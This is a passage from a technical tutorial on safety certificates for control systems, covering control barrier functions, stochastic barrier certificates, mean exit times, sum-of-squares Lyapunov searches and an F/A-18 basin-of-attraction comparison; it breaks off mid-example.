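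A disturbance observer estimates d from the difference between predicted and measured motion. The filter then subtracts the estimate and needs a margin only for the estimation error. If the estimate in the worked example is always within 0.02 of d, the worst-case margin falls from 0.4|x| to 0.04|x|, and the operator can reach 0.88 whenever the estimate is exact. Wang, Xiao and Zhang (2025), in *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions*, point out that for this to work, the disturbance must be differentiable, with known bounds on it and its derivatives. Wind gusts, for example, usually aren't differentiable.

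Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, use a margin that grows like 1/h, so they don't need to know a bound on the disturbance. Near the boundary, the margin outweighs any bounded disturbance, so a state that starts strictly inside the set stays strictly inside. The last row of the table looks best partly because 0.01 suits this example. At h = 0, the margin is infinite and the filter has no defined command. Replacing 1/h with 1/(h + σ) for a small σ fixes this, but choosing σ properly requires a bound on the disturbance.

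### When the input acts only through higher derivatives

Suppose a cart with position x1 and velocity x2 must not hit a wall at x1 = 1. The input is its acceleration, so dx1/dt = x2 and dx2/dt = u. With h = 1 - x1 we get dh/dt = -x2, which doesn't contain u. If the cart is moving too fast, no input can correct dh/dt at that moment. The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the input appears, which is 2 here. Limits on the position of a robot arm or a car usually have this problem.

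A high-order CBF applies the barrier condition twice. Let

ψ = dh/dt + p1 h = -x2 + p1(1 - x1).

If ψ stays nonnegative, then dh/dt ≥ -p1 h and the cart never hits the wall. Since dψ/dt does contain u, the filter can enforce dψ/dt ≥ -p2 ψ. With p1 = p2 = 1, this condition becomes u ≤ 1 - x1 - 2x2. For higher relative degrees, one repeats the step.

The guarantee covers only starting states where both h and ψ are nonnegative. With p1 = 1, the cart's speed must not exceed its distance from the wall, which excludes a cart at distance 0.5 with speed 0.8. Setting p1 = 1.6 includes it. Ames and colleagues call this linear case an exponential CBF and likewise choose the constants based on the starting state. They also describe a simulation in which two such functions keep a walking robot's swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, so it lands on a stepping stone.

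Disturbances are harder to handle here. In adaptive cruise control, where a car must keep its distance from the one ahead, a disturbance may affect the distance directly, while the engine force affects it only through the speed. Differentiating twice then brings in the derivative of the disturbance, which may be unknown or may not exist. Wang, Xiao and Zhang therefore replace the disturbance with a bound before each differentiation. The worst-case term is D|y|, where D bounds the disturbance and y measures its effect on h, but |y| can't be differentiated at zero, so they use the smooth upper bound y^2/(4k) + kD^2 with a constant k > 0. When |y| = 1, as in the cruise control example, choosing k = 1/(2D) makes this bound equal to the worst-case term, D. They prove that, for any relative degree, a Lipschitz controller satisfying the final inequality keeps the system safe against every disturbance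 bounded by D. The proof assumes that the state starts inside all the intermediate sets and that the input has no limit.

The cruise control disturbance is "unmatched", meaning that the input can't cancel it directly. For a matched disturbance, any CBF designed without disturbances also works with an ISSf term, because the disturbance has no effect on h wherever the input has none. An unmatched disturbance can still lower h at states where the input has no effect on it, and there the natural dynamics alone must resist the disturbance. Cohen, Ong and Ames (2026), in *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping*, ease this requirement by letting the filter scale α up or down as it runs, so the condition has to be checked only on the boundary of the safe set and outside it.

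If the check still fails, Cohen and colleagues construct a new barrier function by backstepping. They first treat an intermediate quantity, such as the velocity, as if it were the input, and design a safe value for it. They then choose the real input so that this quantity follows the safe value closely enough. They do this for systems built as a chain of such steps and for a class that includes quadrotors, and test it in simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor. The construction yields input-to-state safety, so the safe set may still grow with the disturbance, and it assumes an unlimited input.

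### When the actuator is too weak

Real motors and brakes have limits, so the quadratic program may have no solution. In the worked example, the natural pull at x = 0.9 is 0.171 inwards. To hold the state there against a disturbance of 0.2, the controller must add at least 0.029. If the actuator can only deliver 0.01, no filter can guarantee that the state stays within |x| ≤ 0.9, and the largest interval for which a filter can guarantee this is about |x| ≤ 0.886.

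Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, work out when a tunable ISSf term fits within the input limits. Let σ be the most that an available input can add to dh/dt. At a given state, a suitable command exists exactly when

ε(h) ≥ |∇h · g|^2 / (∇h · f + α(h) + σ),

provided the denominator is positive. A smaller ε gives more robustness but needs a stronger actuator. For ε = ε0 e^(λh), the condition is linear in λ and the logarithm of ε0, so a linear program can choose both in advance from a sample of states.

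Their theorem requires the condition only on the original safe set, but a disturbance can push the state outside that set, so the condition must hold on the enlarged set. In the worked example with ε = 10 and |u| ≤ 0.02, the filter requires u ≤ -0.009 at x = 0.9, which is within the input limit, and the condition holds throughout |x| ≤ 0.9. Yet with d = 0.2, even u = -0.02 leaves an outward velocity of 0.009 at x = 0.9, and from there the state escapes to infinity.

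Li and colleagues test the method on a simulated car that follows another car as it brakes to a stop. Their parameters kept the commands within the car's limits and kept a shorter gap than the hand-tuned parameters from earlier work, which led to commands outside those limits. They sampled 2,000 states and report a spacing of 0.1, but covering their stated ranges of distance and speed at that spacing would take millions of states. The simulation is evidence that the method works in that scenario, but it does not guarantee that the method works across the whole safe set.

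Another approach is to build the safe set around a manoeuvre that the actuator can certainly perform. If the cart's acceleration is limited to |u| ≤ 1, full braking from speed x2 takes a distance of x2^2/2, so the cart is safe as long as

h = 1 - x1 - x2^2/2 ≥ 0

while it moves towards the wall. The high-order CBF with p1 = p2 = 1 took no account of the limit. At speed 1 it demands a distance of 1, twice what braking needs. At speed 3 it accepts a distance of 3, where braking would need 4.5, and it then asks for an acceleration of -3 that the cart can't produce.

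For more complicated systems there is no such formula, so a backup CBF computes the manoeuvre while the system runs. It needs a backup controller and a small backup set that this controller is known to keep invariant within the input limits. A state counts as safe if the backup controller would bring it to the backup set within a fixed time T without violating a constraint on the way. Every such state has at least one admissible command, which is the backup controller's own.

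The resulting safe set depends on how well the backup controller reaches the backup set. In *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead use a different controller to reach the backup set and blend it smoothly into the backup controller on arrival. They prove that an admissible command still always exists in the new set, and that any Lipschitz controller meeting the barrier conditions along the predicted trajectory keeps the state there. The proof assumes an exact model without disturbances. The conditions must also hold at every instant up to T, but a computer checks only finitely many instants, and van Wijk and colleagues assume that these are close enough together.

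Dynamic safety margins, which Freire and colleagues study, allow for disturbances. The method uses a stabilising controller that can bring the system to rest at any of a continuous family of equilibria, and the chosen equilibrium is called the reference. The margin measures how far the system would stay from every constraint if it headed for the current reference. The filter adjusts both the input and the reference. Its optimisation problem always has a solution, because the filter can keep the reference fixed and let the stabilising controller act. Freire and colleagues prove that these margins are robust CBFs for the combined state and reference. They construct the margins either from an ISS-Lyapunov function or by predicting trajectories that converge towards one another. The method needs a known bound on the disturbance, and the stabilising controller must make each equilibrium input-to-state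 stable.

### Safe but stuck

To pursue convergence as well as safety, one can put the CLF condition into the same quadratic program and allow it to give way:

minimise |u|^2 + pδ^2 subject to dV/dt ≤ -γ(V) + δ and dh/dt ≥ -α(h).

The variable δ measures how far the controller departs from the required convergence, and the constant p sets the penalty for that departure. In adaptive cruise control, V represents the driver's chosen speed and h the distance to the car ahead. The controller gives up the chosen speed when the car ahead is slow and returns to it when the road clears. Xu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that combined both aims in one function and offered no controller when they conflicted.

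The filter then guarantees safety but not convergence. A robot heading straight for a target behind a round obstacle may stop at the obstacle's edge, because the filter removes the part of its motion that points into the obstacle and no motion remains. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, a 2026 paper on training the nominal controller, notes that such an unwanted equilibrium is unavoidable with a linear nominal controller and one round obstacle. At best the equilibrium is unstable, so that trajectories from almost every starting state escape it. In the paper's simulation, the initial controller had a stable unwanted equilibrium, and trajectories from a whole region of starting states converged to it. After training, every simulated trajectory reached the target. The CLF constraint doesn't reliably solve the problem either, since it introduces other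 unwanted equilibria, according to *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026).

A filter can even shrink the basin of attraction of a system that would otherwise return from everywhere. Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, analyse this fully for two-dimensional linear systems with one straight boundary. One of their cases is a damped spring,

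dx1/dt = x2, dx2/dt = -x1 - 0.2x2 + u,

with the safety rule x2 ≥ x1/2 - 1 and a nominal command of zero. Without the filter every state returns to rest. With it, the spring can stay stretched at x1 = 2, where the filter holds it with a constant force of 2. On the boundary, dx1/dt = x1/2 - 1, so a state there with x1 above 2 moves away along the boundary forever. It never breaks the rule and never comes back.

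Kiss and colleagues prove that if the motion along the boundary of the safe set is stable by itself, the filtered system returns to its resting state from every starting point, whatever the constant α in α(h) = αh. If that motion is unstable, the basin has an edge. For the spring with α below about 0.296, the edge is a closed loop around the resting state. Above that value, it consists of the trajectories that lead to the unwanted equilibrium. In both cases the safe part of the basin is bounded.

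In one application of the result, a filter keeps a model test car's sideslip angle (the angle between where the car points and where it travels) at or below 2 degrees. Below 12.9 metres per second, the filtered car always returns to straight driving. At 30 metres per second, a car starting with zero sideslip recovers only if its initial turning rate is between -5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range, the filter still enforces the sideslip limit, but it has to steer harder and harder as the car spins faster. A real steering system would reach its limit, and the guarantee on sideslip would then fail too.

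In three dimensions, stable motion along the boundary is no longer enough to prevent permanent oscillation. Kiss and colleagues give an example of a system that is stable both with the filter active and with it inactive, but switching between the two drives almost every simulated trajectory into such an oscillation.

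## What can be proved when the noise has no bound?

Most of the guarantees so far assume a limit on the disturbance. The standard model of random noise has none:

dx = f(x) dt + ε dW,

where W is Brownian motion. Over a short time Δt, the state moves by f(x)Δt plus a random push from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε√Δt, independent of all earlier pushes. Very large pushes are rare, but any size is possible.

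As the first section noted, unbounded noise eventually drives the worked example out of its basin. It also drives the state out of any bounded region if it acts in every direction. From every state in the region, the probability of leaving within the next unit of time is at least some fixed p > 0. The probability of staying for n units is therefore at most (1 - p)^n, which tends to zero as n grows, however strongly the dynamics pull inwards.

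### Ville's inequality

A noisy trajectory has no derivative, so the certificate conditions use the expected rate of change of B instead of dB/dt. In one dimension this is

AB = B'(x)f(x) + (ε^2/2)B''(x).

The first term is the rate without noise. The second appears because equally likely steps to the left and right raise the average of B where B curves upwards. If AB ≤ 0, B is a supermartingale along the trajectory, meaning its expected future value is never above its present value.

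If B is a nonnegative supermartingale and is at least 1 on the unsafe set, then by Ville's inequality the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set from x0 is at most B(x0). If each run is stopped when it first reaches the unsafe set, B remains a supermartingale, so its expected final value is at most B(x0). Runs that reach the unsafe set end with B at 1 or more, and the others end with B at zero or more, so the expected final value is at least the probability of reaching the unsafe set. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) made this inequality the basis of a computational method, and *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) presented it alongside the worst-case version.

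For the worked example with constant ε, the inequality gives no useful bound if |x| ≥ 1 is unsafe. B = x^2 fails because AB = ε^2 - 2x^2(1 - x^2) is positive near 0, where the noise can only increase B. Every other choice fails too, because a function with AB ≤ 0 on an interval takes its smallest value at an endpoint. B is at least 1 at both -1 and 1, so it is at least 1 everywhere between them, and the bound is 100%. The true probability is also 100%, since the state is certain to leave eventually.

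A bound below 100% needs either noise that fades to zero at the equilibrium or a process that stops somewhere, such as at the edge of a region or on reaching a target. For example, let ε = 0.3 and stop the worked example when it falls to 0.1 or reaches 1. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, gives the exact probability of reaching one end before the other. Write f = -U', where U = x^2/2 - x^4/4 is the potential, and let

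B(x) = ∫ e^(2U(y)/ε^2) dy from 0.1 to x, divided by the same integral from 0.1 to 1.

This B has AB = 0 and rises from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. It gives a 2.6% probability of reaching 1 first when the system starts at 0.5, and a 29% probability when it starts at 0.8.

In higher dimensions such formulas are rarely available, so one searches for a polynomial B. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, does this for a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

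dx1 = x2 dt, dx2 = (-x1 - x2 - 0.5x1^3) dt + σ dW.

The spring starts within 0.1 of position -2 and velocity 0, and velocities of 2.25 or more are unsafe. The process stops when the state comes within 0.5 of the origin or leaves the square |x1| ≤ 3, |x2| ≤ 3, so the bound does not cover the effect of noise after the spring has nearly come to rest. For σ = 0.1, a polynomial of degree 4 gives an upper bound of 82.4% on the probability of reaching the unsafe set, and one of degree 10 lowers this to 15.7%. For σ = 0.5, the same increase in degree only lowers the bound from 100% to 77.1%.

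The true probability at σ = 0.1 is probably far below 15.7%. Without noise, a trajectory from the centre of the starting set reaches a peak velocity of about 1.9, and noise of this size would typically change that peak by less than 0.1.

### Bounds over a finite time

If the process never stops and the noise never fades, one can let B rise slowly. Suppose AB ≤ c for some constant c ≥ 0, with the other conditions as before. Then B + c(T - t) is a supermartingale up to time T, because the second term falls at least as fast as B is expected to rise. It starts at B(x0) + cT, and it is at least 1 if the state reaches the unsafe set before T. By the same argument as above,

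probability of reaching the unsafe set by time T ≤ B(x0) + cT.

*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces this approach to work by Harold Kushner in 1967, which Steinhardt and Tedrake extended in 2012. For systems that move in steps, *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) describes a version that accounts for B's tendency to shrink. It requires the expected next value of B to be at most B/α + β, with α ≥ 1 and β ≥ 0.

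In the worked example, B = x^2 satisfies the condition with c = ε^2. From 0 with ε = 0.3, the probability of reaching 1 or -1 within 10 units of time is therefore at most 90%. A better B lowers this to 2.8%. Let τ(x) be the mean time to reach 1 or -1 from x, which satisfies Aτ = -1, and take

B(x) = 1 - τ(x)/τ(0).

Then c = 1/τ(0), and the bound from 0 is T/τ(0), or about T/350. No B that depends on the state alone can give a smaller bound for times up to τ(0), because B has to rise on average from B(0) to 1 in time τ(0), so c must be at least (1 - B(0))/τ(0).

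A certificate that also depends on time can come as close as one likes to the true exit probability. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* relaxes the partial differential equation that this probability satisfies into inequalities. If the true probability is strictly below the required threshold for every starting state, some polynomial satisfies these inequalities. The theorem assumes a bounded safe set with a smooth boundary and noise that acts in every direction. It therefore covers the worked example but not Prajna's spring, where the noise acts only on the velocity.

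### How long does small noise take?

For small ε, the theory of Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell gives the mean exit time without a certificate. To follow a path φ(t) that differs from the natural motion, the state needs help from the noise, and the cost of the path is

I = (1/2) ∫ |dφ/dt - f(φ)|^2 dt.

The probability of staying close to a path is roughly e^(-I/ε^2), so the exit path with the smallest I dominates all the others. In the worked example, that path climbs from 0 to 1 at the speed at which the undisturbed state would fall back, so the noise has to supply twice that speed. This gives I = 2∫|f| dx, which is twice the potential barrier's height of U(1) - U(0) = 1/4.

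Each stretch of time gives the noise another attempt to push the state out, with a success probability of about e^(-0.5/ε^2). The mean exit time therefore grows like e^(0.5/ε^2). As Berglund explains, the theorem gives only this exponent, but it also holds for systems without a potential. Kramers' law supplies the factor in front, which here is 2π/√(U''(0)|U''(1)|) = 4.44, or half of that because there are two ways out:

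mean exit time ≈ 2.2 e^(0.5/ε^2).

This is about 600 units of time at ε = 0.3 and about 600,000 at ε = 0.2, so cutting the noise by a third keeps the state in the basin a thousand times longer. These are the times the state takes to get clear of the basin. It first touches the edge, at 1 or -1, after a little over half as long, about 350 and 330,000 units, because a state at the edge is roughly as likely to fall back as to escape.

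Berglund also cites a theorem by Martin Day that the exit time is approximately exponentially distributed for small noise. A system that has survived long is then no closer to leaving than a new one, and the probability of an exit within time T is about T divided by the mean exit time, when T is much shorter than that mean.

Kramers' law is an approximation that becomes exact as ε tends to zero, so it doesn't give a proven bound for any particular ε. In one dimension, the exact integral gives a mean exit time of about 630 at ε = 0.3, where Kramers' law gives 575. In higher dimensions, a full proof of the law came only in 2004, for systems that move down the gradient of a potential. *Eyring-Kramers formula for the mean exit time of non-Gibbsian elliptic processes* (2025) treats a wider class of systems.

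### Can a controller guarantee safety with probability one?

A safety filter can replace dh/dt with Ah, the expected rate of change of h, and require Ah ≥ -h. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed that the state then stays in the safe set forever with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes this with plain Brownian motion, dx = dW, and h = x. Here Ah = 0, so the condition holds wherever h is positive, but Brownian motion eventually becomes negative with probability one. The faulty proof steps through the times when h crosses a certain level. Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often in an instant, so the steps never get past the first crossing. The 2023 paper lists five later papers that used the false guarantee.

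The condition does give a weaker guarantee. If h never exceeds M, the probability of staying safe for time T is at least h(x0)e^(-T)/M, by an argument like the one for Ville's inequality.

To keep the system safe with probability one, the controller's inward push must grow without limit near the boundary. If h has noise of constant size σ, an inward drift of σ^2/(2h) is enough to keep it from ever reaching zero. But an unlimited push is not always enough, as So and colleagues show. A drift of 1/√h also grows without limit, but too slowly, and h still reaches zero with positive probability. No real actuator can produce either drift, so if the noise persists at the boundary, a real controller can only make an exit less likely.

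### Probabilistic basins

If the noise vanishes at the equilibrium, the state can settle there for good. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, define the p-region of attraction as the set of starting states that converge to the equilibrium with probability at least p. Suppose V is positive definite and AV < 0 wherever V < c, except at the equilibrium. They prove that the state then stays in this set and converges with probability at least

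1 - V(x0)/c.

To apply this to the worked example, let the noise be proportional to the state:

dx = (-x + x^3) dt + 0.3x dW.

With V = x^2, the condition holds for x^2 < 0.955, and a trajectory starting at x = 0.5 converges with probability at least 74%. With V = x^10, the condition holds only for x^2 < 0.595, but the lower bound for the same starting point rises to 98.7%, because V at 0.5 is now a much smaller fraction of its value at the edge of the region. Without noise, the two functions would certify the same sets. With noise, the bound depends on the values of V as well as the shape of its sublevel sets.

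Noise can even help the state converge. In an example by Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, the equation dx = ax dt + σx dW has the solution

x(t) = x0 e^((a - σ^2/2)t + σW(t)).

When a = 0.4, the state diverges without noise but converges to 0 with probability one when σ = 1. Its mean still grows like e^(0.4t) because rare runs become enormous. V = x^2 is therefore not a supermartingale, but |x|^0.1 is one away from 0.

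Su and colleagues test their method on the planar system from the first section whose basin ends at a closed loop, adding noise of 0.5 times each coordinate. They train a small neural network to solve a stochastic version of Zubov's equation, whose true solution is below 1 exactly where the probability of converging is positive. A verifier then checks the inequalities. The network fails this check near the equilibrium, so a quadratic V covers that part. The guaranteed probability is the probability of reaching the inner region times the probability of converging from there. It falls to zero at the edge of the verified region, though that region is larger than the one from a polynomial certificate. Of 10,000 simulated runs from one point outside the deterministic basin, more than 10% converged.

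### Learned supermartingales

Neustroev and colleagues train networks to certify that a system reaches a target without entering an unsafe set. They divide the state space into cells and bound V and AV over each one, so the proof covers every state, not just the training samples. Their two test systems, an inverted pendulum with a neural controller and a linear system with noise proportional to the state, are both two-dimensional. For each, they certify at least a 90% probability of reaching the target safely. On a laptop, training needed about 3 verification passes for the pendulum, averaging 15 seconds each, and about 11 for the linear system, averaging 21 seconds each.

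They also report a probability of at least 90% of staying in the target afterwards, but over unlimited time the pendulum is certain to leave. Its noise is constant, whereas their theory assumes noise that vanishes at the equilibrium. Their conditions also require V to fall only outside a small inner set. Each time the noise carries the state out of that set, the state has another chance to leave the target, so the 90% can only apply to a single such excursion.

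*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) builds the cell-by-cell bounds into the training loss, so the certificate is proved as soon as the loss reaches zero. To certify a probability of 90%, V must be at most 1 on the starting states and at least 10 on the unsafe ones, with AV < 0 in between. This method works for systems of up to five dimensions and can train the controller together with the certificate. The number of cells grows exponentially with dimension, so for larger systems, up to at least ten dimensions, the paper checks random samples of states instead. This shows with high confidence that the inequalities hold on all but a small fraction of states. It doesn't prove the bound on the probability, because trajectories may pass through the states where the inequalities fail.

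### Probability bound or worst-case proof?

A worst-case proof covers every disturbance within a limit, including one that an adversary chooses. Prajna notes that if the noise has no limit, the result of a worst-case analysis will usually be that the system is unsafe. Setting a limit that excludes only the rarest disturbances may not help. Suppose the noise in the worked example has ε = 0.2 and acts as a series of constant pushes that each last 0.1 units of time. The pushes have a standard deviation of 0.63, so a limit that covers 99.7% of them would be about 1.9. That is five times the largest disturbance for which any interval is robustly invariant, yet the state typically stays in the basin for hundreds of thousands of units of time.

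A probability bound, on the other hand, depends on the noise model. In Brownian noise, pushes are independent from moment to moment, so they mostly cancel out, unlike a steady wind. As an earlier section showed, a constant push of 0.4 carries the worked example from 0 to 1 in about 17 units of time. Under the noise model with ε = 0.2, an average push that large over the same period would be about eight standard deviations from the mean. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) addresses the case where the noise distribution is unknown.

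A worst-case proof is therefore appropriate when the disturbance has a physical limit and may persist, follow a pattern or come from an opponent. A probability bound is suitable when engineers have measured the noise well, stated the operating time and set a failure rate they can accept. That rate must account for the number of machines running. If each of 1,000 robots has a 0.1% chance of failing during a mission, one will fail on average.

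## How are certificates computed, and when does the search fail?

Most of the certificates so far are for systems small enough to work out by hand. For a larger system, an engineer needs a procedure that finds V and proves that it satisfies the required inequalities at every state in a region. Such procedures exist for polynomial systems with up to about ten state variables, but they often certify only part of the basin, and some stable systems have no certificate of the type they search for.

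### Starting from the linear part

Let A be the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the equilibrium. If all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts, solving the matrix equation from the second section with Q = I gives a function V = x^T Px that decreases along trajectories of the linear system and, near the equilibrium, of the nonlinear system too. The equation is linear in the entries of P, so a computer can solve it directly even for hundreds of states.

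For the planar system from the first section, dx1/dt = -x2 and dx2/dt = x1 + (x1^2 - 1)x2, this gives V = 1.5x1^2 - x1x2 + x2^2. Along the full nonlinear system,

dV/dt = -x1^2 - x2^2 - x1^3 x2 + 2x1^2 x2^2.

The quadratic terms in dV/dt come from the linear part of the system and dominate near 0. Farther out, the other terms can outweigh them, so we still need to find the largest level c such that dV/dt is negative throughout V ≤ c, except at 0. A plot gave c = 2.25 earlier, but nobody can read such a plot in seven dimensions, and evaluating dV/dt at many sample points may miss a point where it isn't negative.

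### Sum-of-squares programming

If f and V are polynomials, sum-of-squares (SOS) programming can replace the plot. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is intractable in general, even at degree four. But a sum of squares is never negative, and a computer can search for one efficiently.

In the worked example with V = x^2, we have -dV/dt = 2x^2 - 2x^4. This is negative beyond 1, so it is not a sum of squares. However, it only has to be nonnegative on the set V ≤ γ. We therefore look for a multiplier s(x), itself a sum of squares, such that

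-dV/dt - s(x)(γ - V(x)) is a sum of squares.

Inside the set, both s and γ - V are nonnegative, so -dV/dt must be nonnegative too. With s = ax^2, the expression becomes

(2 - aγ)x^2 + (a - 2)x^4,

which is a sum of squares exactly when a ≥ 2 and aγ ≤ 2. For a fixed γ these are linear inequalities in a, and they have a solution if γ ≤ 1, namely a = 2. When γ is below 1, the leftover term 2(1 - γ)x^2 makes the decrease strict. The method therefore certifies every interval |x| ≤ √γ with γ < 1, as the calculation by hand did.

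With more variables, the polynomial is a sum of squares if and only if it equals z^T Qz, where z is the vector of monomials of up to half its degree and Q is some symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Finding Q is a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which standard solvers exist. In the example, z = (x, x^2) and Q is diagonal with entries 2 - aγ and a - 2. *Robust estimations of the Region of Attraction using invariant sets* (Iannelli, Marcos and Lowenberg, 2019) gives the number of rows in Q for n variables and degree 2d as the binomial coefficient "n + d choose d". For degree six, Q has 10 rows with two variables, 120 with seven and 1,771 with twenty.

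Some polynomials, such as x^4y^2 + x^2y^4 - 3x^2y^2 + 1, are never negative but are not sums of squares, so the search can miss a valid V. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) gives a system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a certain degree, but SOS programming finds none of that degree. The paper also proves that for homogeneous systems, in which every term of f has the same degree, the search always succeeds at some high enough degree if a polynomial Lyapunov function exists.

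### Searching for V itself

If V is unknown as well, its coefficients multiply those of s. The problem is then bilinear and no longer convex. A common remedy, the V-s iteration, starts from the quadratic V of the linear part and measures progress with an ellipsoid p(x) ≤ β, whose shape the engineer chooses. It repeats three steps:

1. Hold V fixed, and find the largest γ for which some multiplier proves that V falls on V ≤ γ.
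2. Find the largest β for which the ellipsoid p ≤ β fits inside V ≤ γ, again with a multiplier as proof.
3. Hold γ, β and the multipliers fixed, and find a new V that satisfies all the conditions.

In practice, solvers tend to return a V well inside the constraints in step 3, which leaves room for γ and β to grow. But a solver could also return the old V, since it already satisfies the conditions. In *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*, Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas call a formal theory of this step an open question. Sequential quadratic programming, the subject of *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026), instead changes all the unknowns together by solving a series of simpler approximations.

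A freer V can recover much of what a quadratic one loses. For dx/dt = x(x - 1)(x + 2), the best interval from V = x^2 covered two thirds of the basin. With

V = x^2 + x^3/2 + x^4/10,

the set V < 1.6 is exactly the interval from -2 to 1, and dV/dt is negative there except at 0, so this V certifies the whole basin.

The region also need not be a sublevel set of V. Iannelli and colleagues use one function to describe a forward invariant region and another to prove convergence inside it. On a five-state aircraft model, this method certified a larger region than the V-s iteration but took 21 to 46 minutes instead of 14. In *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares*, Wang, Han and Egerstedt (2018) search for a barrier function whose region lies where a given V decreases. They prove that the largest such region is at least as large as the best sublevel set of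 that V. The search may not find this largest region because it stops at local optima.

### Adding disturbances

An unknown quantity becomes an extra variable with a multiplier of its own. Suppose that the worked example has an error δx with |δ| ≤ 0.2, so that 0.04 - δ^2 ≥ 0. For V = x^2 and γ = 0.8, the multipliers 2x^2 and 5x^2 give

-dV/dt - 2x^2(0.8 - x^2) - 5x^2(0.04 - δ^2) = 5x^2(δ - 0.2)^2.

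The right side is a square, so V cannot increase anywhere in V ≤ 0.8, and it strictly decreases on any smaller level set. This proves the bound |x| < √0.8 from the third section, even if δ varies with time.

If a disturbance d with |d| ≤ 0.2 acts directly on the velocity, SOS programming can still verify the barrier certificate B = x^2 - 0.25 from the fourth section. The inequality only has to hold where 0.25 - x^2 is zero, so the multiplier of that term may have either sign:

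-dB/dt - (2x^2 - 0.16)(0.25 - x^2) - (0.04 - d^2) = (x - d)^2 + 0.34x^2.

At x = 0.5 and x = -0.5, B therefore falls for every allowed d.

When a system has unknown constant parameters, Iannelli and colleagues look for one region from which it converges to the equilibrium for all parameter values, but they let the Lyapunov function V depend on the parameters. This is less conservative than requiring the same V for all values. They assume that the parameters do not move the equilibrium.

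### Computing the basin on a grid

Zubov's equation describes the whole basin, and for systems with few states one can solve it numerically. Over a short time h, the equation implies

W(x) ≈ 1 - e^(-hΨ(x)) (1 - W(x + h f(x))).

A program stores W at a grid of states, sets it to 0 very close to the equilibrium and to 1 outside the grid, and applies this formula repeatedly until the values settle. States where W stays clearly below 1 form the estimated basin. As the grid and the time step become finer, the estimate approaches the part of the basin from which trajectories never leave the grid.

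For a robust basin, the program maximizes the right side of Zubov's equation over all allowed disturbances. The result is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which describes best or worst choices along a trajectory. In *Gain preserving Lyapunov functions for perturbed and controlled systems*, Grüne attributes this extension to work with Camilli and Wirth. The solution may have kinks where two disturbances are equally bad, so the theory uses viscosity solutions, which need not be differentiable.

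The storage needed grows exponentially with dimension. At 100 points per axis, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 values and one with seven needs 10^14, or about 800 terabytes. Interpolation also introduces errors, so this W, like any approximate one, still needs checking between the grid points.

*Synthesizing Robust Domains of Attraction for State-Constrained Perturbed Polynomial Systems* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the grid by relaxing the robust Zubov equation into inequalities and searching for a polynomial W that satisfies them. The search is a single convex SOS problem, so it doesn't alternate between V and multipliers. Under the paper's assumptions, there are suitable polynomials whose certified regions fill all but an arbitrarily small volume of the robust basin. The equilibrium must stay in place under every disturbance, so the method covers the error δx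 above but not the push d.

### Two control laws for the F/A-18

Several F/A-18 Hornet fighters crashed after entering the "falling leaf", an out-of-control motion that tests of the original control law had not revealed. The US Navy and Boeing revised the control law in 2001. Standard linear stability margins were similar for both laws, so Chakraborty and colleagues compared the two laws' basins of attraction around a steady turn at a 35-degree bank angle.

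They reduced the aircraft and controller to seven states and fitted cubic polynomials to the dynamics. β sets the size of their ellipsoid, which at β = 1 reaches 10 degrees of sideslip, 25 degrees of angle of attack (both measured from the steady turn) and similar limits on the other states. They computed lower bounds on the largest β for which the ellipsoid stays inside the basin of attraction with SOS programming, and upper bounds by running two million simulations per control law, searching for initial states that lead to divergence.

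| Largest ellipsoid inside the basin (β) | Original law | Revised law |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, V from the linear part | 0.0051 | 0.0082 |
| Certified, quadratic V after iteration | 0.89 | 3.72 |
| Certified, quartic V after iteration | 2.01 | 4.30 |
| Upper bound from simulation | 2.30 | 5.90 |

The iteration improved the bounds by a factor of several hundred, but with a quartic V the search took more than seven hours for each law. A quadratic V took about seven minutes.

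Chakraborty and colleagues report that the revised law's certified ellipsoid has about 14 times the volume of the original law's. Both volumes are lower bounds, so the original law's true ellipsoid could be somewhat larger than its certified one. Comparing the revised law's lower bound with the original law's upper bound is safer and still gives a factor of about 9.

The proof applies to the polynomial model, not the aircraft itself. At states sampled randomly inside the simulated upper bounds, the polynomial model differed from the fuller model by less than 10% in 88% of cases for the original control law and about 90% for the revised one. The analysis covers only one flight condition and omits actuator dynamics.

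### Stable systems with no polynomial certificate

Raising the degree of V does not always help. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo found the system

dx/dt = -x + xy, dy/dt = -y,

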